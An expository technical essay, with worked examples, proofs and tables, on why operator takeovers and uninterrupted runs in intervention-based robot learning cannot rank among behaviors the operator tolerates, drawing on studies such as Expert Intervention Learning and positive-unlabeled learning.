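# What uninterrupted robot runs cannot reveal about preferences among acceptable behaviors

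## What a supervised robot's log records

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots in which a human operator watches a robot carry out a task, takes control when its behavior becomes unacceptable, and hands control back once the trouble is over. A computer records the session, and engineers later use the recording to improve the robot. Researchers have tried the method on cars, delivery robots, robot arms and humanoids. Each recording contains interventions (also called takeovers), in which the operator controlled the robot, and uninterrupted runs, in which the operator only watched. An intervention is fairly good evidence that something was going wrong. An uninterrupted run is harder to interpret, because an operator may leave a robot alone when its behavior is excellent or when it is just about good enough. Anyone who wants to learn the operator's preferences from these recordings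 has to decide how much weight to give the uninterrupted runs as evidence.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gave the method the form that much later work follows. An older algorithm, DAgger, made a weighted random choice at every time step between running the robot's action and running a human expert's. Kelly and colleagues argued that this constant switching makes the controls feel sluggish to the expert and makes the expert's actions worse. In their version (HG stands for "human-gated"), the expert alone decides who has control. An expert at an auxiliary steering wheel watched a test car weave between simulated stationary vehicles, took over by turning the wheel, and pressed a button to give control back. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) applied the arrangement to robot arms that work under continuous supervision, with each round of work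 supplying training data for the next. The arrangement is attractive partly because it saves human effort. Interventions concentrate on difficult and failure-prone moments, as the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes, so nobody has to keep recording the whole task.

### What each time step contains

The robot acts in small steps. Its state at each step includes the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and its action might be moving the arm or closing the gripper. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person controls the robot throughout to show it what to do. A reward is a number that scores a step against the goal of the task, and reinforcement learning is training that searches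 for the policy with the highest total reward.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, describe about as bare a log as one could work with. Every 0.2 seconds their system stores five items:

(s, aₙ, aₕ, I, s′)

Each log entry records the current state s, the action aₙ that the robot's policy proposed, the human's action aₕ, the next state s′, and a flag I, which is 1 if the human intervened and 0 if not. The robot executes aₕ when the human intervenes; otherwise it executes aₙ, and the field for aₕ stays empty. The log contains no reward. A three-second stretch without intervention produces fifteen entries, all with I = 0 and no human action.

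Other groups keep more. For one of its robot arms, *I3L* (2026) lists two camera views, the measured angles of seven joints, their estimated velocities, the last gripper command, the action the policy proposed and the command the robot carried out. Each frame also has one of four labels: demonstration, intervention, autonomous, or pre-intervention, which covers the 15 frames just before a takeover. The pre-intervention label comes from counting back from the takeover, not from the operator, on the assumption that whatever provoked the operator happened shortly before. Liu and colleagues store the state, the action, a task reward and a flag for the source of the action. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, kept action labels only from the stretches when the human was driving, so the uninterrupted runs contributed no examples to their policy's training set.

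In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the log also records the operator's threshold, meaning how much accumulated error the operator would tolerate before stepping in. When the operators were human, the researchers asked them for this figure after each intervention. Ordinary logs don't include the threshold, so a learner has to estimate it.

The operator decides when to take over and what to do then. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, therefore write the human as two functions. A gating function gives the probability of an intervention given recent behavior, and a corrective policy supplies the human's actions. Kelly and colleagues use a very simple gating model, or model of when the operator intervenes, in which the human takes over whenever the robot leaves a "permitted set" of states that the human judges safe. They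 also point out that the human has many channels of information that the robot lacks, so an operator may react to something, such as a noise, that the log doesn't record.

None of these logs has a column in which the operator grades a stretch that went uninterrupted.

### Control, success and quality

The intervention flag records only who was in control of the robot, not whether the task succeeded or how well the robot did it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, describe a case in which a robot reaches for a mug and misses, an operator takes over by remote control and corrects the motion, and the robot then resumes and completes the task. They count the whole episode as assisted, even though the last segment is autonomous and the task succeeds. They also want the log to keep the policy's proposed action separate from the executed action during the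 takeover, because otherwise the human's skill is credited to the robot.

A log usually records success as a single yes or no for the whole attempt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI trained policies on up to 96 robots at once, records success separately from control. A flag on every frame shows whether a human or the policy supplied the action, and operators mark each episode as a success or a failure. Supervision can make the success label uninformative. In the deployments of Liu and colleagues, the operator stepped in whenever the robot was heading for failure, so every trajectory in the data eventually completed the task. A label that is the same for every trajectory can't separate good behavior from bad, and Liu and colleagues found that methods that try to estimate the long-run value of actions from stored data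 performed poorly on their data.

Quality, written u, means how good a behavior is by the operator's own preferences. Nobody observes it directly. An episode can be clumsy and still count as a success. *Innata-0* (2026) gives the example of a recording whose overall outcome is success despite missed grasps at the start. Its labeling scheme has a category for success after a retry, which would catch those missed grasps, but the scheme would not show which of two clean grasps the operator prefers.

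Human control does not guarantee good actions either. Peng and colleagues assume that the human's actions are optimal, which is convenient for training but doubtful. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They compared the participants' corrections with the actions of a reference policy trained separately by reinforcement learning. The corrections scored worse than both the policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, also treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad, because a complex body is hard to control remotely.

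In the Teegavarapu study, however, the reference policy learned from a sparse reward, which depends on whether the robot completes the task and not on how. "Suboptimal" therefore means worse at completing the task, which is not the same as less to the operator's liking. The trained policy and the human corrections both had success rates of roughly 70 to 80 percent, yet they often favored different solutions. The study's example of what a sparse reward allows is grasping an object from either the left or the right, since both grasps complete the task and earn the same reward. An operator might care which grasp the robot uses, but neither the control flag nor the success label would show that preference.

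### Five grasps of a mug

In an invented example, a robot arm has to pick up a mug and can grasp it in five ways, A to E. Each grasp has a quality between 0 and 1, determined by the operator's preferences. The operator intervenes when a grasp's quality is below their tolerance threshold of 0.50.

| Grasp | Quality u (hidden from the learner) | What the operator does | Flag I in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
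| A | 0.95 | nothing | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | nothing | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | nothing | 0 |
| D | 0.52 | nothing | 0 |
| E | 0.30 | takes over | 1 |

A, B, C and D make up the tolerated set, which contains every behavior whose quality is at or above the threshold. The example assumes an operator who watches every attempt, judges each grasp as a whole, never reacts late and never changes the threshold. Zhu and colleagues saw real operators fail to react in time, or wait to see whether the robot would recover on its own, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tended to follow a stretch of stalled progress rather than one bad action. The example uses an idealized operator so that inattention can't explain whatever remains unclear in the log.

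The second column of the table is for the reader. The learner, meaning the training algorithm or the person who runs it, has the states, the actions and the flags, but not the five quality values or the figure of 0.50. It can tell A and D apart because their joint angles and camera images differ, but it doesn't have the operator's opinion of the difference.

That opinion is strong, since A is better than D by 0.43, about twice the 0.22 by which D is better than E. But the flag is the same for A and D and changes between D and E, where the gap is smaller. Peng and colleagues call actions that the human leaves alone "human-compatible", a term that fits all four tolerated grasps equally well.

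In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) criticize most methods for ignoring the feedback in time steps without an intervention, which they say carry crucial information about how good the state and the chosen action are. They are plainly right in some cases. For example, the operator's silence during D and takeover at E are informative about how D compares with E. It is harder to tell whether a learner can conclude anything from this log about whether the operator prefers A or D, because the operator was silent both times. If it can't, A and D are a tie, meaning that the data cannot rank them, whether or not the operator prefers one, as the operator does here.

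### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Whether a log of more than five grasps would settle the matter depends on whether the quantity of interest is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it under the stated assumptions. Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term to economics in 1949, and Manski (2022) sets out his reasoning in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. Koopmans proposed imagining that we know the full probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and asking which questions would still be open. Those questions are identification problems, and more data of the same kind doesn't help answer them. The rest are statistical problems, which become less severe as observations accumulate. According to Manski, the only ways to address an identification problem are to make stronger assumptions or to collect a different kind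 of data.

The mug log can illustrate both sorts of problem. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often the robot ends up in grasp E, and the true share is one attempt in five. With 25 independent attempts, the standard error is 0.08, which is large for a share of 0.2. With 2,500 attempts it falls to 0.008, so the problem was that the log was too short, and running the robot for longer fixes it.

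Now suppose the same person wants to know whether the operator prefers A or D, and again runs the robot for 2,500 attempts. The log records more instances of both, all with a flag of 0. The person can now be very confident that this operator doesn't interrupt A or D, but the first two uninterrupted grasps had already shown that. Asking the operator to rate the successful runs would provide a different kind of data, which another month of watching would not.

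*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the general problem of inferring a reward function, the counterpart of u here, from demonstrations or from comparisons between trajectories. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. The paper represents a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂.

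They add that whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Let g be whatever one wants to work out from the reward function. The data source is sufficient for g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that all the reward functions that fit the data agree on g. Someone who only wants the robot to stop using grasp E doesn't need to know the order of A and D, but someone who wants it to pick the operator's favorite grasp does.

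For the mug, f takes the five quality values and the threshold and returns the flags 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Here, g returns yes if A is better than D and no otherwise. The log is enough to determine g only if g is the same for every set of quality values that could have produced those flags.

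## Work out which comparisons the log can settle

Two operators with opposite preferences among A through D could have produced the flags 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Ana has the quality values from the mug example, which fall from 0.95 for A to 0.52 for D, with E at 0.30. Ben also has E at 0.30, but his values for the other four are reversed, rising from 0.52 for A to 0.95 for D. Both have a threshold of 0.50, so both take over only during E. Someone who has only the flags can't tell whether the operator was Ana, who prefers A to D, or Ben, who prefers D to A.

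### The threshold model

The same difficulty arises with any log from an operator who behaves as the mug example assumes. Let x be a behavior, such as one grasp, with quality u(x), and let τ be the operator's tolerance threshold. In the threshold model, the operator intervenes exactly when quality is below the threshold:

I(x) = 1 if u(x) < τ

I(x) = 0 if u(x) ≥ τ

Let T be the tolerated set.

Suppose a log contains behaviors x₁ to xₙ with flags I₁ to Iₙ. The likelihood of the log is the probability that the model assigns to it, and each entry contributes two factors:

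L(u, τ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | earlier entries) · P(Iᵢ | xᵢ, u, τ)

The factor p is the probability that the robot tries xᵢ. The robot can't observe u, and whatever it has learned about the operator comes from earlier entries, so p is the same for every u. The factor P is 1 if the flag matches the model and 0 if it doesn't.

If any other quality function v, with threshold σ, has the same tolerated set T, then for every x, v(x) is below σ exactly when u(x) is below τ, because both conditions mean that x lies outside T. Each factor P therefore has the same value under v as under u, so L(v, σ) = L(u, τ). This holds for every n, and so for logs of any length.

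If two quality functions have different tolerated sets, some behavior belongs to only one of the sets, and a single log entry for that behavior rules out one of the functions. From the flags, we can therefore learn which of the behaviors the robot tried are in T, but nothing more about u. T is called a superlevel set, which robotics papers usually shorten to "level set". The proof covers only the flags; what the operator does after taking over is separate evidence.

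The log can rank two behaviors only when one was tolerated and the other provoked a takeover. If x is tolerated and y is not, every v in the consistent set has v(x) ≥ σ > v(y), so x is better. If both are tolerated, swapping their quality values gives another function with the same tolerated set and the opposite order, so the log cannot rank them. The same swap shows that the log cannot rank two behaviors that both provoked a takeover.

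Real operators don't follow the model closely. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a takeover when the robot's current action has a low estimated value. On held-out data, 11 percent of the takeovers it predicted occurred, and it predicted 45 percent of those that did occur. A rule based on too little progress over the last several steps did better, at about 18 and 61 percent. Participants were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making insufficient progress, which may have favored the progress rule.

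Better prediction of takeovers doesn't necessarily break ties, though. Under the progress rule, the operator takes over with one fixed probability when progress is below a cutoff and another when it is above. So two stretches of behavior above the cutoff have the same chance of a takeover, even if one is much better. The proof still holds with these two probabilities in place of 1 and 0. The tie breaks only if the chance of a takeover varies with quality among behaviors on the same side of the cutoff.

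### Counting pairs and orderings

Assume the operator finds no two of the five grasps equally good. Five grasps make ten pairs. The log settles four of them, A over E, B over E, C over E and D over E, and leaves the six pairs among A, B, C and D open. There are 5! = 120 ways to order five grasps from best to worst, and the flags rule out all but the 4! = 24 that put E last.

With k tolerated behaviors and m rejected ones, the log settles

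k · m of the (k + m)(k + m − 1) / 2 pairs

and leaves

k! · m! of the (k + m)! orderings.

| Tolerated (k) | Rejected (m) | Pairs settled | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 of 45 | 56% |
| 95 | 5 | 475 of 4,950 | 9.6% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 of 4,950 | 2% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 of 4,950 | 0% |

The share of comparisons the log can settle is highest, at slightly more than half, when the operator rejects about half of the behaviors. From there, it falls as the robot improves. If all of a robot's hundred distinct behaviors are acceptable, the log contains no comparisons, just when an engineer might want to stop removing failures and start choosing among good behaviors.

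Ten thousand more runs with the same four tolerated grasps would not change this. The operator would stay silent in every run under each of the 24 remaining orderings, so a learner that considered the orderings equally probable before the new runs would still do so afterwards. A ranks above D in 12 of the 24, so the probability that the operator prefers A to D would stay at one half.

Variety helps only a little. If each of the ten thousand runs uses a new grasp and the operator tolerates them all, the log shows that each grasp is better than E. The log then settles 10,004 of about 50 million pairs, or 0.02 percent, and the operator's favorite could now be any of 10,004 candidates instead of four.

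A more sophisticated learner can't get around this by processing the flags differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A neural network trained on the mug log will output five numbers, and those for A and D will probably differ. But if the flags are the only evidence about the operator, that difference comes from something else, such as the network's starting weights or the similarity of the camera images.

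### Expert Intervention Learning

Expert Intervention Learning is a training method that assumes the threshold model. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), then expanded the account and added a test with an inconsistent expert in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They argue that a learner would have to consult the expert everywhere to become optimal everywhere, but that it can learn "good enough" behavior much faster by finding the boundary of what the expert accepts.

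The expert in the model considers some combinations of state and action good enough. While the robot stays among these, the expert leaves it alone, even if the robot chooses actions the expert would not have chosen. As soon as the robot leaves them, the expert takes over and steers it back.

The learner fits a score function Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Q is a cost, so lower values are better, unlike with u, and the robot picks the action with the lowest score. A cutoff B separates good enough from bad. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and remark that its exact value is irrelevant. This is what the proof above suggests, since shifting every score and the cutoff by the same amount changes no flag.

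Each part of the log puts a constraint on Q. Training penalizes violations with a hinge loss, which is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

| Part of the log | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's actions the expert left alone | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Robot's last actions before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Human's actions during a takeover | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

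The total loss is the sum of the top two rows plus λ times the bottom row. Spencer and colleagues set λ to 1. They also have to decide how far before a takeover the bad part begins. In the driving experiments they chose 15 steps, or about three meters, because the car's controller planned that far ahead.

In the mug example, let Q be 0.50 minus quality, so that the threshold B is 0. Under Ana's preferences, behaviors A, B, C and D score −0.45, −0.30, −0.10 and −0.02, and E scores 0.20. Ben's preferences reverse the four scores for A to D. The hinge loss is zero for all five behaviors in both cases. Training changes Q only where the loss is above zero, so if a learner working for Ana reaches Ben's scores, training will not correct them.

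The robot will nevertheless act on the difference. It picks the lowest score, which means A under Ana's scores and D under Ben's. The lowest score always belongs to a tolerated grasp once the learner has fitted the log, and the hinge loss doesn't constrain the order of tolerated grasps. So the method learns reliably to avoid E and then chooses among the rest by an order for which the flags supply no evidence. (The printed hinge losses also have no safety margin. A score of exactly B for all five grasps would cost nothing either, although it violates the strict inequality for E.)

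The constraint on human actions ranks some tolerated behaviors. If the operator takes over from E and uses A, the learner must score A above every alternative in that state. This assumes that people demonstrate their favorite action when they take over, which is doubtful given the measured quality of real corrections. The constraint also applies only in states where takeovers happen.

Spencer and colleagues prove that, over repeated rounds of driving and retraining, at least one learned policy has an expected loss close to that of the best single Q for all the collected data. The gap shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue. The guarantee holds even if the only feedback is an emergency stop button, with no human actions to copy. But the policy is near-optimal only in terms of the hinge loss, and a policy that always uses grasp D has the same loss on the flags as one that always uses A.

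They also show why the uninterrupted runs are worth keeping. In their counterexample, a robot reaches a fork where turning left always leads to a rescue by the expert and turning right never does. A learner that trains only on the expert's actions, as HG-DAgger does, can copy the rescue perfectly and still turn left every time. Expert Intervention Learning labels the left turn as bad and the right turn as good enough, so it learns to turn right. The flags can settle comparisons like this one, between actions on opposite sides of the threshold.

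### What the small car learned

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that used a laser rangefinder to locate itself on a map. At each step, the car's controller chose among 64 short paths. It scored each path as a weighted sum of five features, and the method learned the weights. The features were whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how near it came to an obstacle, how far it strayed from a reference route, and a constant.

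On a physical car, the researchers compared Expert Intervention Learning with HG-DAgger and with behavior cloning, in which the human drives throughout and the learner copies. The hardest part of the course was a sharp right turn. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one complete expert demonstration, then went through 24 rounds of driving and retraining, with 70 steps per round. The researchers told the human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering.

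| Method | Expert samples before collisions stopped | Total samples before collisions stopped | Jerkiness after 24 rounds | Mean distance to obstacles after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

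Behavior cloning never stopped colliding. Expert Intervention Learning needed more samples than HG-DAgger to stop colliding, but it then steered more smoothly, with 38 percent less jerkiness. Spencer and colleagues attribute the smoother steering to the uninterrupted runs. During takeovers at a corner, the human mostly swerves abruptly. HG-DAgger copies that swerving, whereas Expert Intervention Learning also learns that the smooth stretches before a takeover were acceptable.

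The "good enough" policy kept an average of 0.396 meters from obstacles, while the human kept 0.675. A car that passes a wall at 0.4 meters without hitting it or steering abruptly gives this supervisor no reason to intervene, so the log contains nothing that would teach the policy to keep a greater distance. The human may have preferred more room or may have driven that way out of habit. The experiment doesn't show which, because nobody asked the driver to compare a close pass with a wide one. The experiment also involved only one supervisor at one corner, and the published table gives no measure of variation, so the exact size of the gap deserves less weight than its direction.

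The simulation results look better than the proof seems to allow. The simulated expert was a program with its own score function, so Spencer and colleagues could grade every action the learner took, including those the program had tolerated. Expert Intervention Learning came closest to the program's preferences, measured both by expert samples and by total samples. This result needs an explanation if flags can't rank tolerated actions.

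Part of the reason is probably that the program's score function was a weighted sum of the same features as the learner's, whereas the proof lets v be any function. If both must be weighted sums of those features, a long and varied log that determines the boundary also determines the weights, apart from their overall scale, which is enough to rank everything. The program's corrections also helped, and Spencer and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

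Modeling a person's preferences as a weighted sum of features is a strong assumption. Suppose distance to the wall is the only feature, and the log shows that the driver took over at 0.1 meters but not at 0.4 or 0.7. A weighted sum that ranks 0.4 above 0.1 must also rank 0.7 above 0.4, because its score keeps rising with distance. But a driver who likes 0.4 best and finds 0.7 a bit too far toward the other side would have produced the same log.

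### Strict, lenient and inconsistent experts

Spencer and colleagues could also vary the simulated expert's threshold, which they could not do precisely with a human. They tried five settings, from an expert who intervened at the slightest fault to one who hardly ever did, and compared the learners after 200 time steps. The middle of the range worked best. A very strict expert did most of the driving, which supplied more samples but kept the learner out of the varied situations it could have learned from. A very lenient expert gave neither corrections nor demonstrations, and the learner failed to learn.

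The pair counts have a similar shape. Here is what Ana's log would settle if she had held a different threshold throughout:

| Threshold | Tolerated | Pairs settled | Orderings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 of 10 | 120 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D | 4 of 10 | 24 |
| 0.55 | A, B, C | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| 0.70 | A, B | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| 0.90 | A | 4 of 10 | 24 |
| 0.98 | none | 0 of 10 | 120 |

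The row for 0.90 settles no more pairs than the row for 0.50, but its pairs matter most for choosing a grasp because they show that A is better than each of the others. Ana would have to take over during four of the five grasps to reveal this, and most of the appeal of supervising a robot is not having to take over so often.

All of these rows assume that she applies the threshold consistently. In another experiment, Spencer and colleagues used a driving game in which the learner started from raw pixels and the expert was a neural network. The network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad states were logged as good and some good ones as bad. Spencer and colleagues report that, as a result, the training objective had no unique minimizer and the learned policy depended heavily on its starting weights. Their method and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at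 first and then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

Consistency does not guarantee a unique solution, since Ana's log is consistent and still fits 24 orderings. Inconsistency adds a different problem. If an operator tolerates D on Monday and takes over during D on Tuesday, no quality function with a fixed threshold explains both days. Any function the learner produces will get some of the flags wrong, and which ones may depend on where training started.

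### Indifference or a weak preference

One might object that if the operator is happy with A, B, C and D, the learner has nothing more to find out, and a robot that uses D every day is doing its job. Spencer and colleagues start from this premise. They write that in tasks like driving and manipulation, where several approaches work, "the user doesn't really care to distinguish" between them. They also acknowledge the method's limits, saying that it succeeds when the expert is consistent and people want only performance above some threshold.

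The reply is right if the only goal is fewer takeovers, since neither A nor D causes one. But if the goal is to please the operator, choosing D lowers the quality for Ana by 0.43 on every mug, and choosing A lowers it by the same amount for Ben.

So the reply depends on whether not intervening is good evidence that the operator doesn't care. Intervening takes effort, so an operator who would have preferred A may still let the robot do D. Korkmaz and Bıyık's gating model represents this effort as c. The operator compares the value of the action they would take with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and becomes likely to intervene when the difference exceeds c. Awkward controls raise c, so the operator tolerates a larger difference.

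A version without randomness shows where a tolerance threshold could come from. Suppose an operator who takes over can always manage a grasp of quality 0.95. The gain from taking over is 0.95 − u(x), and the operator does so when the gain is greater than c. This is the same as intervening when u(x) is below 0.95 − c, so a cost of 0.45 produces the threshold of 0.50. Compare Ana with Carla, who really is indifferent and gives A, B, C and D a quality of 0.95 each:

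| Grasp | Ana's gain from taking over | Carla's gain from taking over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 |
| D | 0.43 | 0 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.65 |

At a cost of 0.45, Ana and Carla both take over only during E, so their logs are identical. Ana's preference for A over D is almost strong enough to make her intervene, while Carla has no such preference. If better controls lowered the cost to 0.20, Ana would also take over during C and D, and Carla's behavior would stay the same. The lack of other takeovers at 0.45 therefore can't be evidence of indifference rather than weak preference, because it is certain under either explanation.

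Indifference is also a rather specific hypothesis. If we include orderings in which the operator finds some grasps equally good, the number that fit the log rises from 24 to 75, and A, B, C and D are all equal in only one of them. Indifference may still be probable, since people often don't care how a robot picks up a mug, but anyone who treats the tie as indifference is adding an assumption about the operator.

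Researchers usually don't know how much effort intervening takes either. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c, which represents that effort, by hand for each task, and in their simulations they tuned it so that interventions made up less than 30 percent of the time steps. This tuning produces a plausible rate of takeovers but doesn't measure anyone's effort. Their model also assumes that the operator decides whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. If Ana expects A but the robot does D, her decision not to intervene reflects her opinion of A.

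Some experimental evidence suggests that people can tolerate a robot's behavior while preferring another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to place colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm onto a better course at any time. If left alone, the robot was set to succeed in 75 percent of attempts for half of the participants and 25 percent for the other half. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would increase their pay.

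People corrected the more competent robot earlier, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. The researchers measured how far the robot's motion had diverged from the correct goal when a participant first stepped in. With direct, efficient movements, the average was 0.0051 for the competent robot and 0.0078 for the incompetent one. With movements designed to reveal the robot's goal early, the averages were 0.0047 and 0.0075. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

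The correct hole was the same for both robots, and participants presumably wanted the shape to go into it equally in both cases. They tolerated larger deviations from the robot they expected less of. Each participant saw only one robot, so the comparison is between groups, and the statistical tests treated repeated corrections by one person as independent, which may make the difference look more certain than it is. Still, if the result holds up, the threshold in a log depends partly on the robot's reputation at the time. An operator who let D pass during the robot's clumsy first month might well take over during the same grasp a year later, even if their preferences about mugs hadn't changed.

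## Allow for failures the operator missed

In the threshold model, an operator who leaves a grasp alone has seen it and found it acceptable. Real operators sometimes look away, misjudge what the robot is about to do, or reach for the controls too late. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's attempts that were going to fail, and 2.8 percent of the competent robot's. A log from such operators contains failures with a flag of 0, and a learner that treats every uninterrupted run as acceptable will include those failures.

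Positive-unlabeled learning is a family of methods for data like this. These methods train a classifier (a model that sorts examples into two classes) from confirmed examples of one class and unlabeled examples that may belong to either. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes, since many cases go undiagnosed.

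In a robot log, an unacceptable run is like a patient with the disease, and an intervention is like a diagnosis. "Positive" therefore means unacceptable, just as a positive test means illness. Uninterrupted runs are like patients without a diagnosis. Most are fine, but some are failures that the operator missed.

### Estimating the number of missed failures

Suppose a log contains 1,000 runs and 60 interventions. The operator catches 60 percent of unacceptable runs and never interrupts an acceptable one. The log then contains 60 / 0.6 = 100 unacceptable runs, of which the operator missed 40. Those 40 make up 4.3 percent of the 940 uninterrupted runs.

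The calculation uses two quantities. The class prior, π, is the share of all runs that are unacceptable. The detection rate, d, is the share of unacceptable runs that the operator interrupts (the literature calls it the label frequency). If every intervention is justified, then

P(I = 1) = π · d

The log shows only the product, which is 0.06 here. Every row of this table fits the same 60 interventions:

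| Detection rate d | Unacceptable runs | Missed by the operator | Share of the uninterrupted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 40% | 150 | 90 | 9.6% |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 25.5% |

The detection rate therefore has to come from other information. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests finding the class prior from knowledge of the field or by labeling a small random sample. A reviewer could check the recordings of 200 random uninterrupted runs. If 4.3 percent of the 940 are failures, the reviewer should find eight or nine, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out the bottom row of the table, but not to distinguish reliably between 60 and 80 percent detection. The reviewer would also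 have to apply the operator's standard of acceptability rather than their own.

Other methods estimate the detection rate from the log itself by assuming that some kind of behavior is always unacceptable. For example, if dropping the mug is always unacceptable, the detection rate for drops is the share of them that the operator interrupted. But a falling mug is hard to miss, so the operator probably catches a smaller share of less obvious failures.

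False alarms also affect the estimate. Wang and colleagues found that participants corrected 2.0 percent of the incompetent robot's attempts that were going to succeed, and 9.8 percent of the competent robot's. Even the lower rate matters when most runs are acceptable. If our operator catches 60 percent of unacceptable runs but also interrupts 2 percent of acceptable ones, 60 interventions in 1,000 runs imply about 69 unacceptable runs, not the 100 we would estimate without false alarms. About 19 of the interventions were then unnecessary. At a false alarm rate of 9.8 percent, we would expect about 98 interventions even if the robot never failed, which is more than the 60 in this log.

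### Two readings of silence

If false alarms are common and missed failures are rare, it makes more sense to treat the uninterrupted runs as confirmed examples of acceptable behavior and the interventions as the mixture, since some interventions were necessary and others were not. The mathematics is the same with the classes swapped.

The defensible reading depends on the operator's working conditions. An operator who watches six robots at once will miss some failures but probably has a good reason for each takeover, so the interventions are more reliable than the uninterrupted runs. An operator who watches one robot closely, with instructions to take over at the slightest doubt, will miss few failures but interrupt a lot of acceptable behavior, which makes the uninterrupted runs more reliable.

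In the Wang study, people missed the incompetent robot's failures at a higher rate than they interrupted its successes, and the reverse was true for the competent robot. These rates suggest trusting silence less than interruptions with the incompetent robot, and more with the competent one. Wang and colleagues nonetheless advise trusting silence less when the robot is competent. They base this on the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, but their values for it are hard to reconcile with these error rates. Expert Intervention Learning treats both silence and interruptions as confirmed judgments, which is reasonable only if both kinds of error are rare.

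People also differ in what they mean by not reacting. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides of the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. The table below adds up their counts for two studies with volunteers and for the first three studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

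| Strategy | Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to an incorrect move | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | reward | punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | reward | nothing | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | nothing | punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | nothing | nothing | 3 | 10 |

Silence from a reward-focused trainer therefore suggests disapproval, and silence from a punishment-focused trainer suggests approval. Many of the volunteers were reward-focused, probably because some came from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common.

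A robot operator who can only take over or do nothing cannot reward the robot, which leaves only the punishment-focused and inactive strategies. Very few people in these studies chose either one when they could choose freely. Operators may behave differently because, unlike punishing a cartoon dog, taking over a robot prevents damage. Still, the lack of an approval button is not evidence that operators approve when they do nothing.

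Loftin and colleagues turn this into a probability model. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after a move they judge correct and μ⁻ after one they judge incorrect, and misjudges a move with probability ε. So

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

For the operator who catches 60 percent of unacceptable runs and raises no false alarms, μ⁺ is 1, μ⁻ is 0.4 and ε is 0. Silence is 2.5 times as likely after an acceptable run as after an unacceptable one. The odds that a run is acceptable start at 9 to 1 (900 to 100), and silence raises them to 22.5 to 1, which matches the earlier count of 900 to 40. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence doesn't change the odds.

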